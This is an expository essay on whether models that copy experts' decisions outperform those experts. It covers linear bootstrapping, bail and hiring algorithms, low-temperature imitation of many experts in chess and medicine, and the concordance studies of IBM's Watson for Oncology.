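Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting hail. They left out studies in which the judges received feedback, since experts seldom get prompt feedback in practice. The linear models of the judges were more accurate than the judges themselves in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07.

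| Group | Tasks | Average gain from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 | 0.03 |
| Novices | 20 | 0.12 |
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 |
| Scored against an objective fact | 33 | 0.08 |
| Scored against a test result | 15 | 0.07 |
| Scored against someone's opinion | 4 | 0.03 |

The figure for experts matches Goldberg's, but its plausible range runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so experts may gain nothing on average. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems, using a slightly smaller set of tasks, the overall figure rose to 0.23 and the order of the groups reversed, with experts gaining 0.22 and novices 0.17. The corrected figures estimate the gain if judgments and criteria were measured better than they were in the studies, so a clinic with ordinary records should not expect gains that large.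 Because the correction reversed the order, the data don't settle whether experts or novices have more to gain.

The zero for medicine understates how well copying worked for physicians, because the category also includes psychologists estimating IQs from inkblot tests, where copies sometimes did much worse than the judges. When nine specialists estimated the chance of coronary artery disease and the researchers checked their answers against angiograms, copying gained 0.07. In a study of 123 physicians who assessed the circulation of intensive-care patients, it gained 0.05.

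In one medical study, 40 general practitioners read descriptions of 20 patients and decided whether to prescribe each an antidepressant. The researchers scored these decisions against those of an expert on the guidelines. Models built to copy the doctors scored 0.05 worse than the doctors themselves.

Part of the explanation may be that each copy had to fit weights for eight cues to only 20 decisions. With so few cases, an equation fits both the doctor's policy and the noise. Even if a doctor had answered at random, the equation would on average have accounted for 42% of the variation in the answers. Fitting noise would shrink the gain from copying, but it wouldn't produce a loss. For the copies to do worse than the doctors, the doctors' departures from their own weighted sums must have tended to agree with the guideline expert. The doctors may well have been following part of the protocol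 that their copies could not, because guidelines on depression tend to ask for a certain combination of symptoms over a certain time, and a weighted sum expresses such a rule badly.

A large recent experiment confirms that the method works for ordinary people, though the benefit is modest. In *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 1,440 Americans guessed the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 guesses for a city and used the curve in place of the guesses. This cut the average error by 0.75°F, from about 16°F, among people who worked unaided, and by 0.63°F among people who had first seen figures for an American city of their choice. The curves helped most with cities in the southern hemisphere, where people made the largest errors, and had no clear effect for American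 cities. A curve can smooth out an odd guess for one month, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about the seasons, such as thinking that July is hot in Sydney.

### Random weights against hiring experts

If consistency explains the copy's advantage, an equation might do well even without the expert's weights. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. They applied the same weights to every candidate and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of three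 sets of candidates.

| Way of combining the seven ratings | Company A | Company B, first set | Company B, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Simple sum | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The figures are correlations with later job performance. Where the weights were random, they are averages over 10,000 runs. Using the same random weights for every candidate predicted performance better than the psychologists did in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run at Company B. At Company B, the psychologists did barely better than an equation that changed its weights for each candidate. The correlations in the bottom row are somewhat inflated because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested those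 weights on the same people.

Random weights can work this well because a candidate who scores well on one quality usually scores well on others, so most sets of positive weights rank the candidates in much the same order. The expert therefore deserves less of the credit when judgmental bootstrapping works, since a copy can outperform its expert even if the expert's weights are poor, provided that each cue counts in the right direction. Adding up the risk factors is a reasonable option for a clinic that has neither outcome data nor a doctor with time to rate hundreds of charts.

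However, every equation in the table depends on seven numbers that the psychologists produced by interviewing the candidates and watching them in group discussions. The experiment shows that the psychologists combined their impressions badly, not that the impressions were unnecessary. More than 20 psychologists worked on each set, so some of the inconsistency may also have come from differences between them. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to study each one separately. A copy of one psychologist would remove only that person's own inconsistency.

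### A model of judges' bail decisions

These equations are simple, and most of the samples are small. The bail research that compared lenient judges with strict ones provides a much larger test. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained one model on outcomes to predict which defendants would fail to return to court, and another only on the judges' decisions to predict whom a judge would jail. The second model, which they call the predicted judge, is a form of judgmental bootstrapping that uses a machine learning method able to capture far more complicated patterns than a weighted sum can.

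To compare the copy with real judges, the researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released. They knew these defendants' outcomes and asked which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so stricter judges had seen similar defendants.

The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the copy had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, failures would have fallen by 13.4%, or it could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing an extra 4.7%. The copy's improvement was roughly half that of the model trained on outcomes, a much larger share than Goldberg's copies achieved.

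Because the copy had learned from many judges, its advantage might have come from averaging their opinions. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore built separate copies of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these copies also outperformed the judges. A copy of the judges again did better than the judges in a second dataset, which covered 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties.

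This result counts against the argument that an expert's unrecorded cues are worth preserving. The judges saw each defendant's clothes, manner and family in the courtroom, while the copy had only the written record. If what the judges saw had helped them, the copy should have done worse than they did. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded information, or the judge's mood, added noise. The finding is an average for one kind of hearing, and a nurse who has watched a patient for an hour may have better cues than a judge. But anyone who wants to keep an expert in charge because of tacit knowledge should be able to show that the expert outperforms a copy that lacks it.

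The copy did worse than the model trained on outcomes because it also learned the judges' regular mistakes. Judges gave too little weight to a defendant's past record and treated some of the riskiest defendants as low risk. The copy could predict many of these decisions from the written record, so they were habits that the copy would repeat.

### A hiring algorithm trained on past screening

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict which applicants would receive an offer. To receive one, an applicant had to get past a human screener, who read the résumé, and then pass interviews with employees. The training data therefore combined the screeners' habits with some information about outcomes, because it also reflected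 how the applicants they chose did in interviews, so the algorithm was not a pure copy of the screeners.

The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company interviewed a random half of the 800 without screening them first, while the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment. By comparing the two halves, Cowgill could estimate how well applicants did if the algorithm chose them but the screeners would have rejected them.

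Those people were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than people both the algorithm and the screeners would have chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by how much code they added and deleted. Many were applicants screeners tended to pass over, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without an employee referral. The algorithm thus reduced a bias present in the company history it was trained on.

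Cowgill explains this with a model in which a screener repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. Strong applicants are more likely to pass the interview, but the screener is biased towards weak ones and picks the strong applicant only when some random influence, such as good weather, overcomes the bias. The records list only who received an offer. The algorithm counts past offers for each type of applicant and always picks the type that received more.

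Suppose strong applicants pass 60% of their interviews and weak ones pass 30%. The table shows what happens over 100 choices.

| How often the screener picks the strong applicant | Offers to strong applicants | Offers to weak applicants | Algorithm's choice | Passes under the screener | Passes under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24 | 18 | Strong | 42 | 60 |
| 20% | 12 | 24 | Weak | 36 | 30 |
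| Never | 0 | 30 | Weak | 30 | 30 |

If a biased screener's random lapses lead them to pick the strong applicant 40% of the time, those lapses serve as an accidental experiment, and the records include enough strong applicants for the algorithm to overcome the bias. At 20%, the records include too few, so the algorithm always picks the weak applicant and does worse than the screener, who sometimes picks the strong one. With these pass rates, the algorithm overcomes the bias only if the screener picks the strong applicant more than a third of the time. Even at 40%, the records understate the difference between the types, because they show only a third more offers to strong applicants, who are twice as likely to pass.

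But noise helps only if the algorithm has some information about outcomes. An algorithm that only copies the expert can do nothing with noise except remove it. Suppose the company had recorded whom the screener chose but not who passed. Weak applicants would be the more frequent choice in all three rows, so the algorithm would always pick them.

This makes it hard to choose whose records to use. Cowgill (2019) points out in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that experts may be too consistent to provide good training data. A doctor who never sends home a certain kind of patient leaves no record of how such patients do at home. The clinic will learn more from a less consistent doctor, but only if it knows the patients' outcomes.

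Relying on lapses is also an inefficient way to learn, and it stops working once the algorithm takes over, because the algorithm always makes the same choice and produces no new accidents. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) propose experimenting on purpose. Their résumé-screening algorithm gives weight to what a firm could learn by interviewing people from groups it has seldom hired, whereas the usual algorithms favour groups with a proven record. Referring borderline patients at random would serve the same purpose but is harder to justify than offering extra interviews.

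### What a copy keeps and what it loses

Fitting an equation to the trusted doctor's decisions would stop the reversals on identical charts, but not the doctor's bias against referring women. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also give that information the wrong weight. Removing noise can even make the bias worse. Suppose the doctor refers 80% of men and 45% of women at a 12% risk. An aid that recommends whatever the doctor usually does would refer every man and no woman at that risk, widening the gap from 35 percentage points to 100.

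If the patient's sex is one of the cues, a simple equation at least shows the bias as a weight that anyone can read, much as a written protocol would. A complicated machine learning model does not show the bias this clearly.

A copy also loses the expert's ability to respond to something rare. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts sometimes notice such facts that no equation includes, but doubt that this helps much overall. Such facts are rare by definition, and people tend to think they have found one when they haven't, because a striking detail makes a good story.

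Replacing an expert with a model of that expert is reasonable if the aim is to be right as often as possible, and studies of judgmental bootstrapping mostly measure something close to that. But a correlation does not account for some errors being much worse than others. Suppose that, over 1,000 patients, a model of a doctor avoids 30 unnecessary referrals the doctor would have made, but misses five emergencies the doctor would have caught from a cue that nobody recorded. The model makes 25 fewer errors. If a missed emergency is as bad as five unnecessary referrals, the model is slightly better, because its five misses are as bad as 25 unnecessary referrals and it avoids 30. If a missed emergency is as bad as ten, the misses are as bad as 50, and the clinic should keep the doctor.

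## What a model gains by imitating many experts

A clinic that trusts one doctor usually employs others who are about as good, and asking all of them is another way to remove one doctor's lapses. Goldberg tried this with the 29 psychologists whose judgments he had modelled, averaging their ratings of each patient and treating the averages as one composite judge's ratings.

| | Accuracy of the judge | Accuracy of a linear copy |
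|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Composite of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Averaging the psychologists' judgments improved on the typical psychologist by 0.07, more than twice the gain from copying a single psychologist. A copy of this composite was slightly less accurate than the composite itself. Different psychologists have lapses on different patients, so averaging had already cancelled most of the lapses that a copy would remove. By the lens model equation, the gain from consistency fell from 0.072 for a typical psychologist to about 0.036 for the composite. The copy also lost about 0.052 because it dropped the psychologists' good judgment outside the weighted sum, which averaging had preserved.

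The best psychologist still outperformed the composite, so Goldberg checked whether agreement with the composite could identify that person. Copies of psychologists who agreed closely with the composite were about as accurate as it was, while copies of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. A clinic that chooses one doctor by reputation could end up with a copy that is much better or much worse than the composite.

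The drawback of averaging is that every clinician has to judge every case. A model trained on many experts' past decisions might avoid this, because it needs only one expert's decision per case.

### How low temperature acts as a vote

A generative model learns to predict what people would write or do next. If it learns from many experts' decisions, it estimates how often they would choose each option in a given case. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms every expert it was trained to imitate.

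They first prove that plain imitation cannot outperform the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have decided each case. A model that chooses each option as often as the experts do gets their average score, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

The model can do better at a lower temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours the most likely option. At a temperature of 1, it chooses each option with the probability it learned. The usual formula for other temperatures raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always chooses the most likely option, the one with the most expert support.

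Suppose a clinic has a heart specialist, a lung specialist and an abdominal specialist, and sees equal numbers of heart, lung and abdominal patients. Each patient has three possible treatments, and only one is right. Each doctor always chooses correctly within their specialty and picks at random outside it, so each is right for about 56% of patients.

For a heart patient, the heart specialist always supports the right treatment, while the other two doctors spread their support evenly. The right treatment therefore gets 56% of the total support and each wrong one gets 22%. The same happens with lung and abdominal patients.

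| Temperature | How often the model chooses the right treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| Near 0 | 100% |

The model becomes perfect even though no doctor is right much more than half the time and nobody identified the specialists. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model achieves transcendence at low enough temperatures exactly when always choosing the most popular option would outperform the best expert. Their proof uses a slightly different temperature formula, but it gives the same result at temperatures near zero. The theorem assumes unlimited training data that covers every kind of case the model will face.

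Whether the most popular option is good depends on how the experts go wrong. Suppose that, outside their specialties, the doctors all choose the same wrong treatment instead of picking at random, so that it gets two-thirds of the support. At low temperature, the model picks that treatment and is never right, even though each doctor is right for a third of patients.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low-temperature copy of an expert whose errors are random will outperform that expert, which is much the same effect as judgmental bootstrapping. Imitating several experts can also correct an individual expert's consistent errors. A copy of the doctor who sends every farmer for an angiogram would do the same, but in a model of the whole department, his colleagues' decisions would outweigh his.

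### Chess players and their blunders

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They trained each model on games from Lichess, a free chess site, between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board or the rules. Each model played 300 games against a chess engine set to three known strengths.

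At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them, so the model capped at 1000 was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The two successes probably came about because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding a few serious mistakes.

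Zhang and colleagues suggest that the failure occurred because a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes mistakes, whereas a 1000 player does resemble a 1500 player who makes many. Moves were indeed less varied in the dataset capped at 1500, but the researchers could compare only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

The network's small size doesn't seem to be what limits it to a rating of about 1500. *CHSM8* (2026) reports 200-game matches between a new chess model and several older ones. The new model was 363 rating points stronger than the network whose training games were capped at 1500, but only 166 points stronger than an equally small network trained without that cap. A network that small can apparently play about 200 points better if it learns from better games.

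Other models had outperformed their training data before the one Zhang and colleagues studied. They note that the Decision Transformer, an earlier generative model, could do better than the best example it had learned from when users specified how well it should perform. A simpler kind of network had also outperformed its teacher. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained one to read handwritten digits after changing 80% of the training labels to random wrong digits. It still read about 92% of new digits correctly. The correct digit was still the most common label, at 20%, compared with about 9% for each of the nine wrong ones. They estimated that 60,000 labels with this error rate were about as useful as 1,000 correct ones.

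The chess and digit experiments both show a model removing errors. Zhang and colleagues say their experiment is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Combining what different experts know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To test these, they built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts each knew part of the network and wrote paragraphs about it, and the researchers trained a language model on those paragraphs.

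Skill denoising works like a vote among the experts in which the most common answer wins. A model that imitated 100 experts, each with 20% of the facts right, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0 but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. The vote worked because, on a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones.

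Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. Some of the simulated experts knew just 1% of the facts, but the model became almost perfect when there were enough of them. The model did better when the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

A model can outperform every expert it imitates even without a low temperature. Suppose a heart specialist is right for 90% of heart patients and 50% of lung patients, and the reverse is true of a lung specialist. If the clinic sees equal numbers of both kinds of patient, each specialist is right 70% of the time. But if each makes 90% of the decisions in their own specialty, a model that simply imitates the records will be right 86% of the time. The proof that plain imitation can't outperform the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes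 that the experts decide each kind of case equally often. Hospital records will have the pattern in this example if patients usually reach the right specialist, but records from a night shift on which one doctor sees everyone won't.

Skill generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one expert may know that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that the enzyme clears a second drug from the body, but neither knows that the two drugs interact. In one experiment, a small Llama model learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of the questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Wording the separate facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step then required only one expert's knowledge.

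Current models are far more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to what they can combine. The findings about data are more useful to someone choosing a panel. Adding experts helps a vote if their mistakes differ, and helps selection if their specialties differ. Adding more doctors with the same training and blind spots may not help with either.

### Pooled labels in medicine

Groups of doctors usually diagnose better than their typical member. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined independent diagnoses of online cases and found that even pairs outperformed individuals. Accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine, and groups of nonspecialists outperformed individual specialists in the specialists' own fields. Diagnoses can be combined even when doctors don't choose from a fixed list.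 One rule tested in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* gives a doctor's first diagnosis one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on, then adds up each diagnosis's points across the group.

It is harder for a group to outperform its best member. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy*, a study of spinal images, groups outperformed their best reader when members were about equally skilled, but the best reader did better alone when skill varied too much. A clinic should therefore listen to one doctor if it has good evidence that this doctor is much more accurate than the others, and reputation is not good evidence of accuracy.

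A majority vote among experts can find more cases than any one of them alone, but it can still miss some that discussion would catch. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retinal specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease separately, then discussed every image on which they disagreed. Measured against the grades they finally agreed on, each specialist had found between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote had found 88%. The other 12% were identified only in discussion, where a specialist who had noticed something could point it out to the others. But they discussed only disagreements, so if all three had missed the same lesion, the final grade would still be wrong.

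Guan and colleagues used the same disease to test how a model should learn from a panel of doctors. The doctors agreed with one another on only 55% of images, and with their own earlier grades on 71%. The usual method is to average the doctors' grades for each image and train a network on the averages. Guan and colleagues instead trained a network to predict each doctor's grade separately, then combined the predictions.

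| Method | Errors on new images |
|---|---|
| Train on the doctors' average grade | 23.8% |
| Predict each doctor, then average | 21.9% |
| Predict each doctor, then take a weighted average | 20.6% |

One plausible reason for the improvement is that the network could attribute a harsh grade to a doctor's strictness instead of to the image. The weights depended on how well the combined predictions for some doctors matched other doctors' grades, so a doctor who was right when colleagues were wrong could lose influence. *REALM* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, treating each person's labels as a mixture of right answers and random guesses and estimating the proportion of each. The method needs no record of who is reliable, but a mistake shared by most labellers would look like a right answer.

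Skin cancer diagnosis gives a clear example of a shared mistake. In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (2020), Hekler, Kather and colleagues used 804 images of melanomas and harmless moles, each judged by about 21 dermatologists. They trained one network on the dermatologists' majority votes and another on biopsy results. When tested against biopsies, the network trained on votes was right 64% of the time and the one trained on biopsies 74%.

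The dermatologists' majority votes were right for 65% of the test images, and the network trained on those votes did no better. It matched the votes on 75% of the images, so it had evidently learned some of the dermatologists' mistakes. It could do so only because those mistakes followed a pattern in the images. Every lesion had looked suspicious enough for someone to order a biopsy, so the cases were harder than usual.

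In a smaller study, *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had 11 intensive-care consultants rate the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). They built models from the ratings and tested them on records from another hospital's patients, who either left intensive care alive or died within the next hour. A model built from the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.25 out of 1. A model built from the vote of only the consultants whose ratings a computer could reproduce most reliably scored 0.44, better than almost all the models of single consultants.

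This suggests that a panel should leave out its least consistent members, but the scoring probably exaggerated the benefit. Only an A counted as right for survivors and only an E for those who died, but a vote among people who disagree tends to land in the middle. The selected panel was only slightly ahead when the researchers used five hours of readings and accepted less extreme ratings.

### One named expert or a panel

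An aid that learns only from the colonel's decisions has no other experts' decisions to offset the colonel's mistakes. A compromise is to train on many experts first and then tune the result to one. *CHSM8* did this for each of 14 famous chess players. Tuning made the model better at predicting the player's moves in 13 of the 14 cases, but by at most 3.2 percentage points, so the tuned models were not much more like the players they were meant to copy. They kept the skill they had gained from many players, with strength within 40 rating points of the original model.

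Pooling is harder to justify when experts differ in their values, but it does little harm if they differ only in the cost ratio. Suppose three doctors agree about every patient's risk but use ratios of 4, 8 and 20. A majority will refer a patient exactly when the doctor with the ratio of 8 would, so the vote follows a policy that one of them holds.

When more than one value is at stake, the experts' vote can produce a policy that none of them holds. Suppose three surgeons each rank the casualties who might get the last unit of blood.

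| Surgeon | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worst hurt | Own unit | Likeliest to recover |
| B | Own unit | Likeliest to recover | Worst hurt |
| C | Likeliest to recover | Worst hurt | Own unit |

Two of the three surgeons put the worst-hurt casualty ahead of the comrade, two put the comrade ahead of the casualty most likely to recover, and two put the casualty most likely to recover ahead of the worst hurt. An aid that follows the majority on each pair would produce a circular ranking, even though each surgeon's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It matters for the In the Moment programme, whose probes often require medics to choose between two casualties. DARPA's plan to match the largest cluster of similar decision-makers reduces the danger, since people in a cluster have roughly the same priorities.

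Following the majority, even a consistent one, can discard useful differences between experts. Two consultants in a study by Sylolypavan and colleagues applied their own standards reliably but rated patients very differently, and the researchers warn that such differences may be valid and clinically useful. A clinic can avoid much of this loss by pooling its doctors' estimates of the probability of an emergency, then choosing the cost ratio separately.

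## Watson for Oncology and the judgment of one hospital

Doctors who work in one hospital share teachers, colleagues and habits, so a panel of them can be as consistently biased as a single expert. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments using advice from such a panel, made up of specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. IBM started selling it around 2014 and by 2018 said that 230 hospitals used it. Most of its customers had never met the doctors it copied, whereas DARPA's aid would have copied the colonel who used it.

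### How the hospital trained the program

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) describes how Watson for Oncology was trained for breast cancer. IBM ran more than 550 test cases through the program, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering scored its treatment options, and engineers fed the scores back in. For each new patient, the program sorted treatments into three groups: "recommended" (the hospital's preferred approach), "for consideration" (an alternative supported by evidence) and "not recommended" (a treatment that might be unacceptable).

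Reporters from the medical news site STAT sat in on a session about bladder cancer for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Three oncologists, meeting with five IBM engineers, had to decide what the program should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation, but the radiation specialist pointed out that they did not have a trial to support every decision. The program still had to give a recommendation, so they worked through the scenarios and supplied one for each.

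In later sessions, the doctors were to enter real cases from their hospital to reinforce the training. The program was trained to match the doctors' judgment and did not learn from whether those patients lived or died.

Accounts differ on how much guidelines and published research contributed to the program's recommendations. McNamara and colleagues mention more than 300 journals and textbooks, along with guidelines the hospital selected. A review by Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, traces the program's knowledge mainly to the hospital's expertise and the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centers. STAT found that the recommendations came from the doctors who trained the program, and that the literature search only supplied supporting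 studies. These accounts are compatible if the doctors mostly followed guidelines where the evidence was firm, and one of the lead trainers, Andrew Seidman, said they did.

Where evidence was limited, the doctors who trained Watson entered their own preferences. Seidman called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomized trials. His argument is reasonable for rare cancers, which a doctor in a small hospital may see once in several years. But even vast experience can't show how patients would have done on treatments the hospital doesn't use.

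The studies displayed beside a recommendation could also mislead users about its source. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked the program about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The program recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally used only when cancer had spread to the nodes. The supporting study it displayed was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and Kang could not find out why the program had recommended the drug.

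### The concordance studies

IBM and its customers evaluated the program mainly by concordance, the share of cases in which an aid and a group of clinicians recommend the same thing. The best-known study is Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, whose authors included IBM staff and Edward Shortliffe, who programmed MYCIN. The study compared the program's advice on 638 breast cancers from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, with that of the hospital's tumor board, a panel of specialists that reviews cases. A case counted as concordant if the program listed the board's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration".

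In the first comparison, 73% of cases were concordant. Some of the board's decisions were two years old by then, so the board reviewed every discordant case again, and concordance rose to 93%. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, reporting an earlier version of the result, presented the rise as evidence that the program had kept up with the science.

That is probably part of the explanation. But Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, objects that the board re-reviewed only the disagreements, so a change of mind could raise the figure but not lower it. If the board had also re-reviewed the agreements and moved away from the program's options in a tenth of them, the figure would have been about 86%. Doctors change their answers even when the science stays the same, as the surgeons did when they judged the same 19 cases twice.

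Coiera also notes that two doctors typed in details from the records by hand, and nobody tested whether they would have entered the same case the same way. The study left out several rarer tumors that the program had not been trained on.

Concordance was lower in South Korea. *Use of a cognitive computing system* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reported 73% concordance for 340 colon cancers at Gil Medical Center in Incheon. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* describes the 73% as the result for "high risk" cases, but it covers all 340. Concordance was 85% among patients having additional treatment, usually after surgery, and 40% among those whose cancer had spread. For 185 advanced stomach cancers, it was 49%. Korea's national insurance did not cover one of the program's regimens, and Korean doctors routinely used a drug combination containing S-1 that American doctors did not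 use.

Agreement also varied with age. A later study, *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018), covered 656 colon cancers at the same hospital. The hospital's treatment matched the program's first choice for 64% of younger patients but only 20% of those aged 70 or over.

A Chinese study by Fengrui Xu and colleagues, summarized in The Hospitalist, was the largest of these. Ten oncologists recommended treatments for 1,977 patients with complex breast cancer, and their choices matched the program's 56% of the time. The three most junior doctors matched it most often, at 68%, though each doctor saw different patients. Wu and colleagues list the reasons the doctors gave for disagreeing. In 48% of the disagreements their clinical judgment differed, in 11% the treatment was unavailable in China, and in 8% the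 program did not include the treatment they wanted. In the remaining 33%, or about one case in seven overall, they thought the program's advice departed from the NCCN guidelines. In these doctors' view, then, the New York specialists' judgment often differed from the American protocol.

Oncologists at Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, tried the program on 31 invented patients. Its advice matched theirs in about a third of the cases, was partly acceptable in another third and was badly off in the rest. With so few cases, the true rate of full agreement could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that includes the oncology department, complained that the program gave too much weight to American studies and too little to studies from elsewhere. The hospital dropped the project.

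All these figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. The table compares two definitions. It also adds the American study by McNamara and colleagues and one from Qingdao, China (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*).

| Place and cancer | Matched the program's first choice | Matched the first choice or a listed alternative |
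|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru, breast, first comparison | 46% | 73% |
| Bengaluru, breast, after the second review | 62% | 93% |
| Incheon, colon (656 cases) | 49% | 66% |
| Qingdao, stomach | 43% | 55% |
| New Jersey, breast | 79% | 88% |

### Agreement between two groups of doctors

Because the program copied doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, a concordance study mostly measures how often another hospital's doctors agree with them. One of the three breast cancer specialists in the New Jersey study had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. She picked the program's first choice 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

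Concordance can also change a lot without any change in how well the program assesses patients. In Qingdao, 55 of the 235 patients received SOX (S-1 plus another drug), which the program did not offer. Tian and colleagues calculate that adding SOX to the program's options would have raised concordance from 54.5% to 77.9%. Another Chinese study in Wu and colleagues' review found 96% agreement for 24 ovarian cancers and 12% for 42 stomach cancers.

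A longer list of alternatives also raises concordance. If a patient has five reasonable options and a program lists three of them at random, the list will include the doctors' choice 60% of the time. Coiera could not tell from the Manipal paper how many alternatives the program usually offered.

Even with a short list and the same drugs, concordance can't show who was right. Suppose a tumor board chooses the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients, and an aid agrees with the board on 80. The aid might agree on the 80 the board got right and correct the other 20, making it right for all 100. Or it might share the board's 20 mistakes and add 20 of its own, making it right for only 60. An aid that agreed with the board on all 100 would be right for 80, which is worse than the first aid and better than the second.

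IBM presented high concordance as a reason to trust the program. When concordance at Manipal fell to 45% for cancers that had spread, IBM wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that the doctors had often overridden sound advice because of a patient's circumstances. This may well be true, and Xu and colleagues also caution that disagreement does not make either side wrong. But a concordance study cannot reveal bad advice if disagreement never counts against the program.

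IBM's better defense was that doctors value a second opinion because it sometimes makes them reconsider. On this view, the program is most useful when it disagrees with them. McNamara and colleagues tested its influence on ten oncologists who did not specialize in breast cancer, showing them its advice along with data on the treatment and outcomes of similar patients. The oncologists changed 39% of their decisions, and the share of their choices that the program rated acceptable rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. The advice was clearly persuasive, but it improved their decisions only if it was right. The best evidence that it was right is that specialists at the same hospital chose an option the program rated acceptable 88% of the time.

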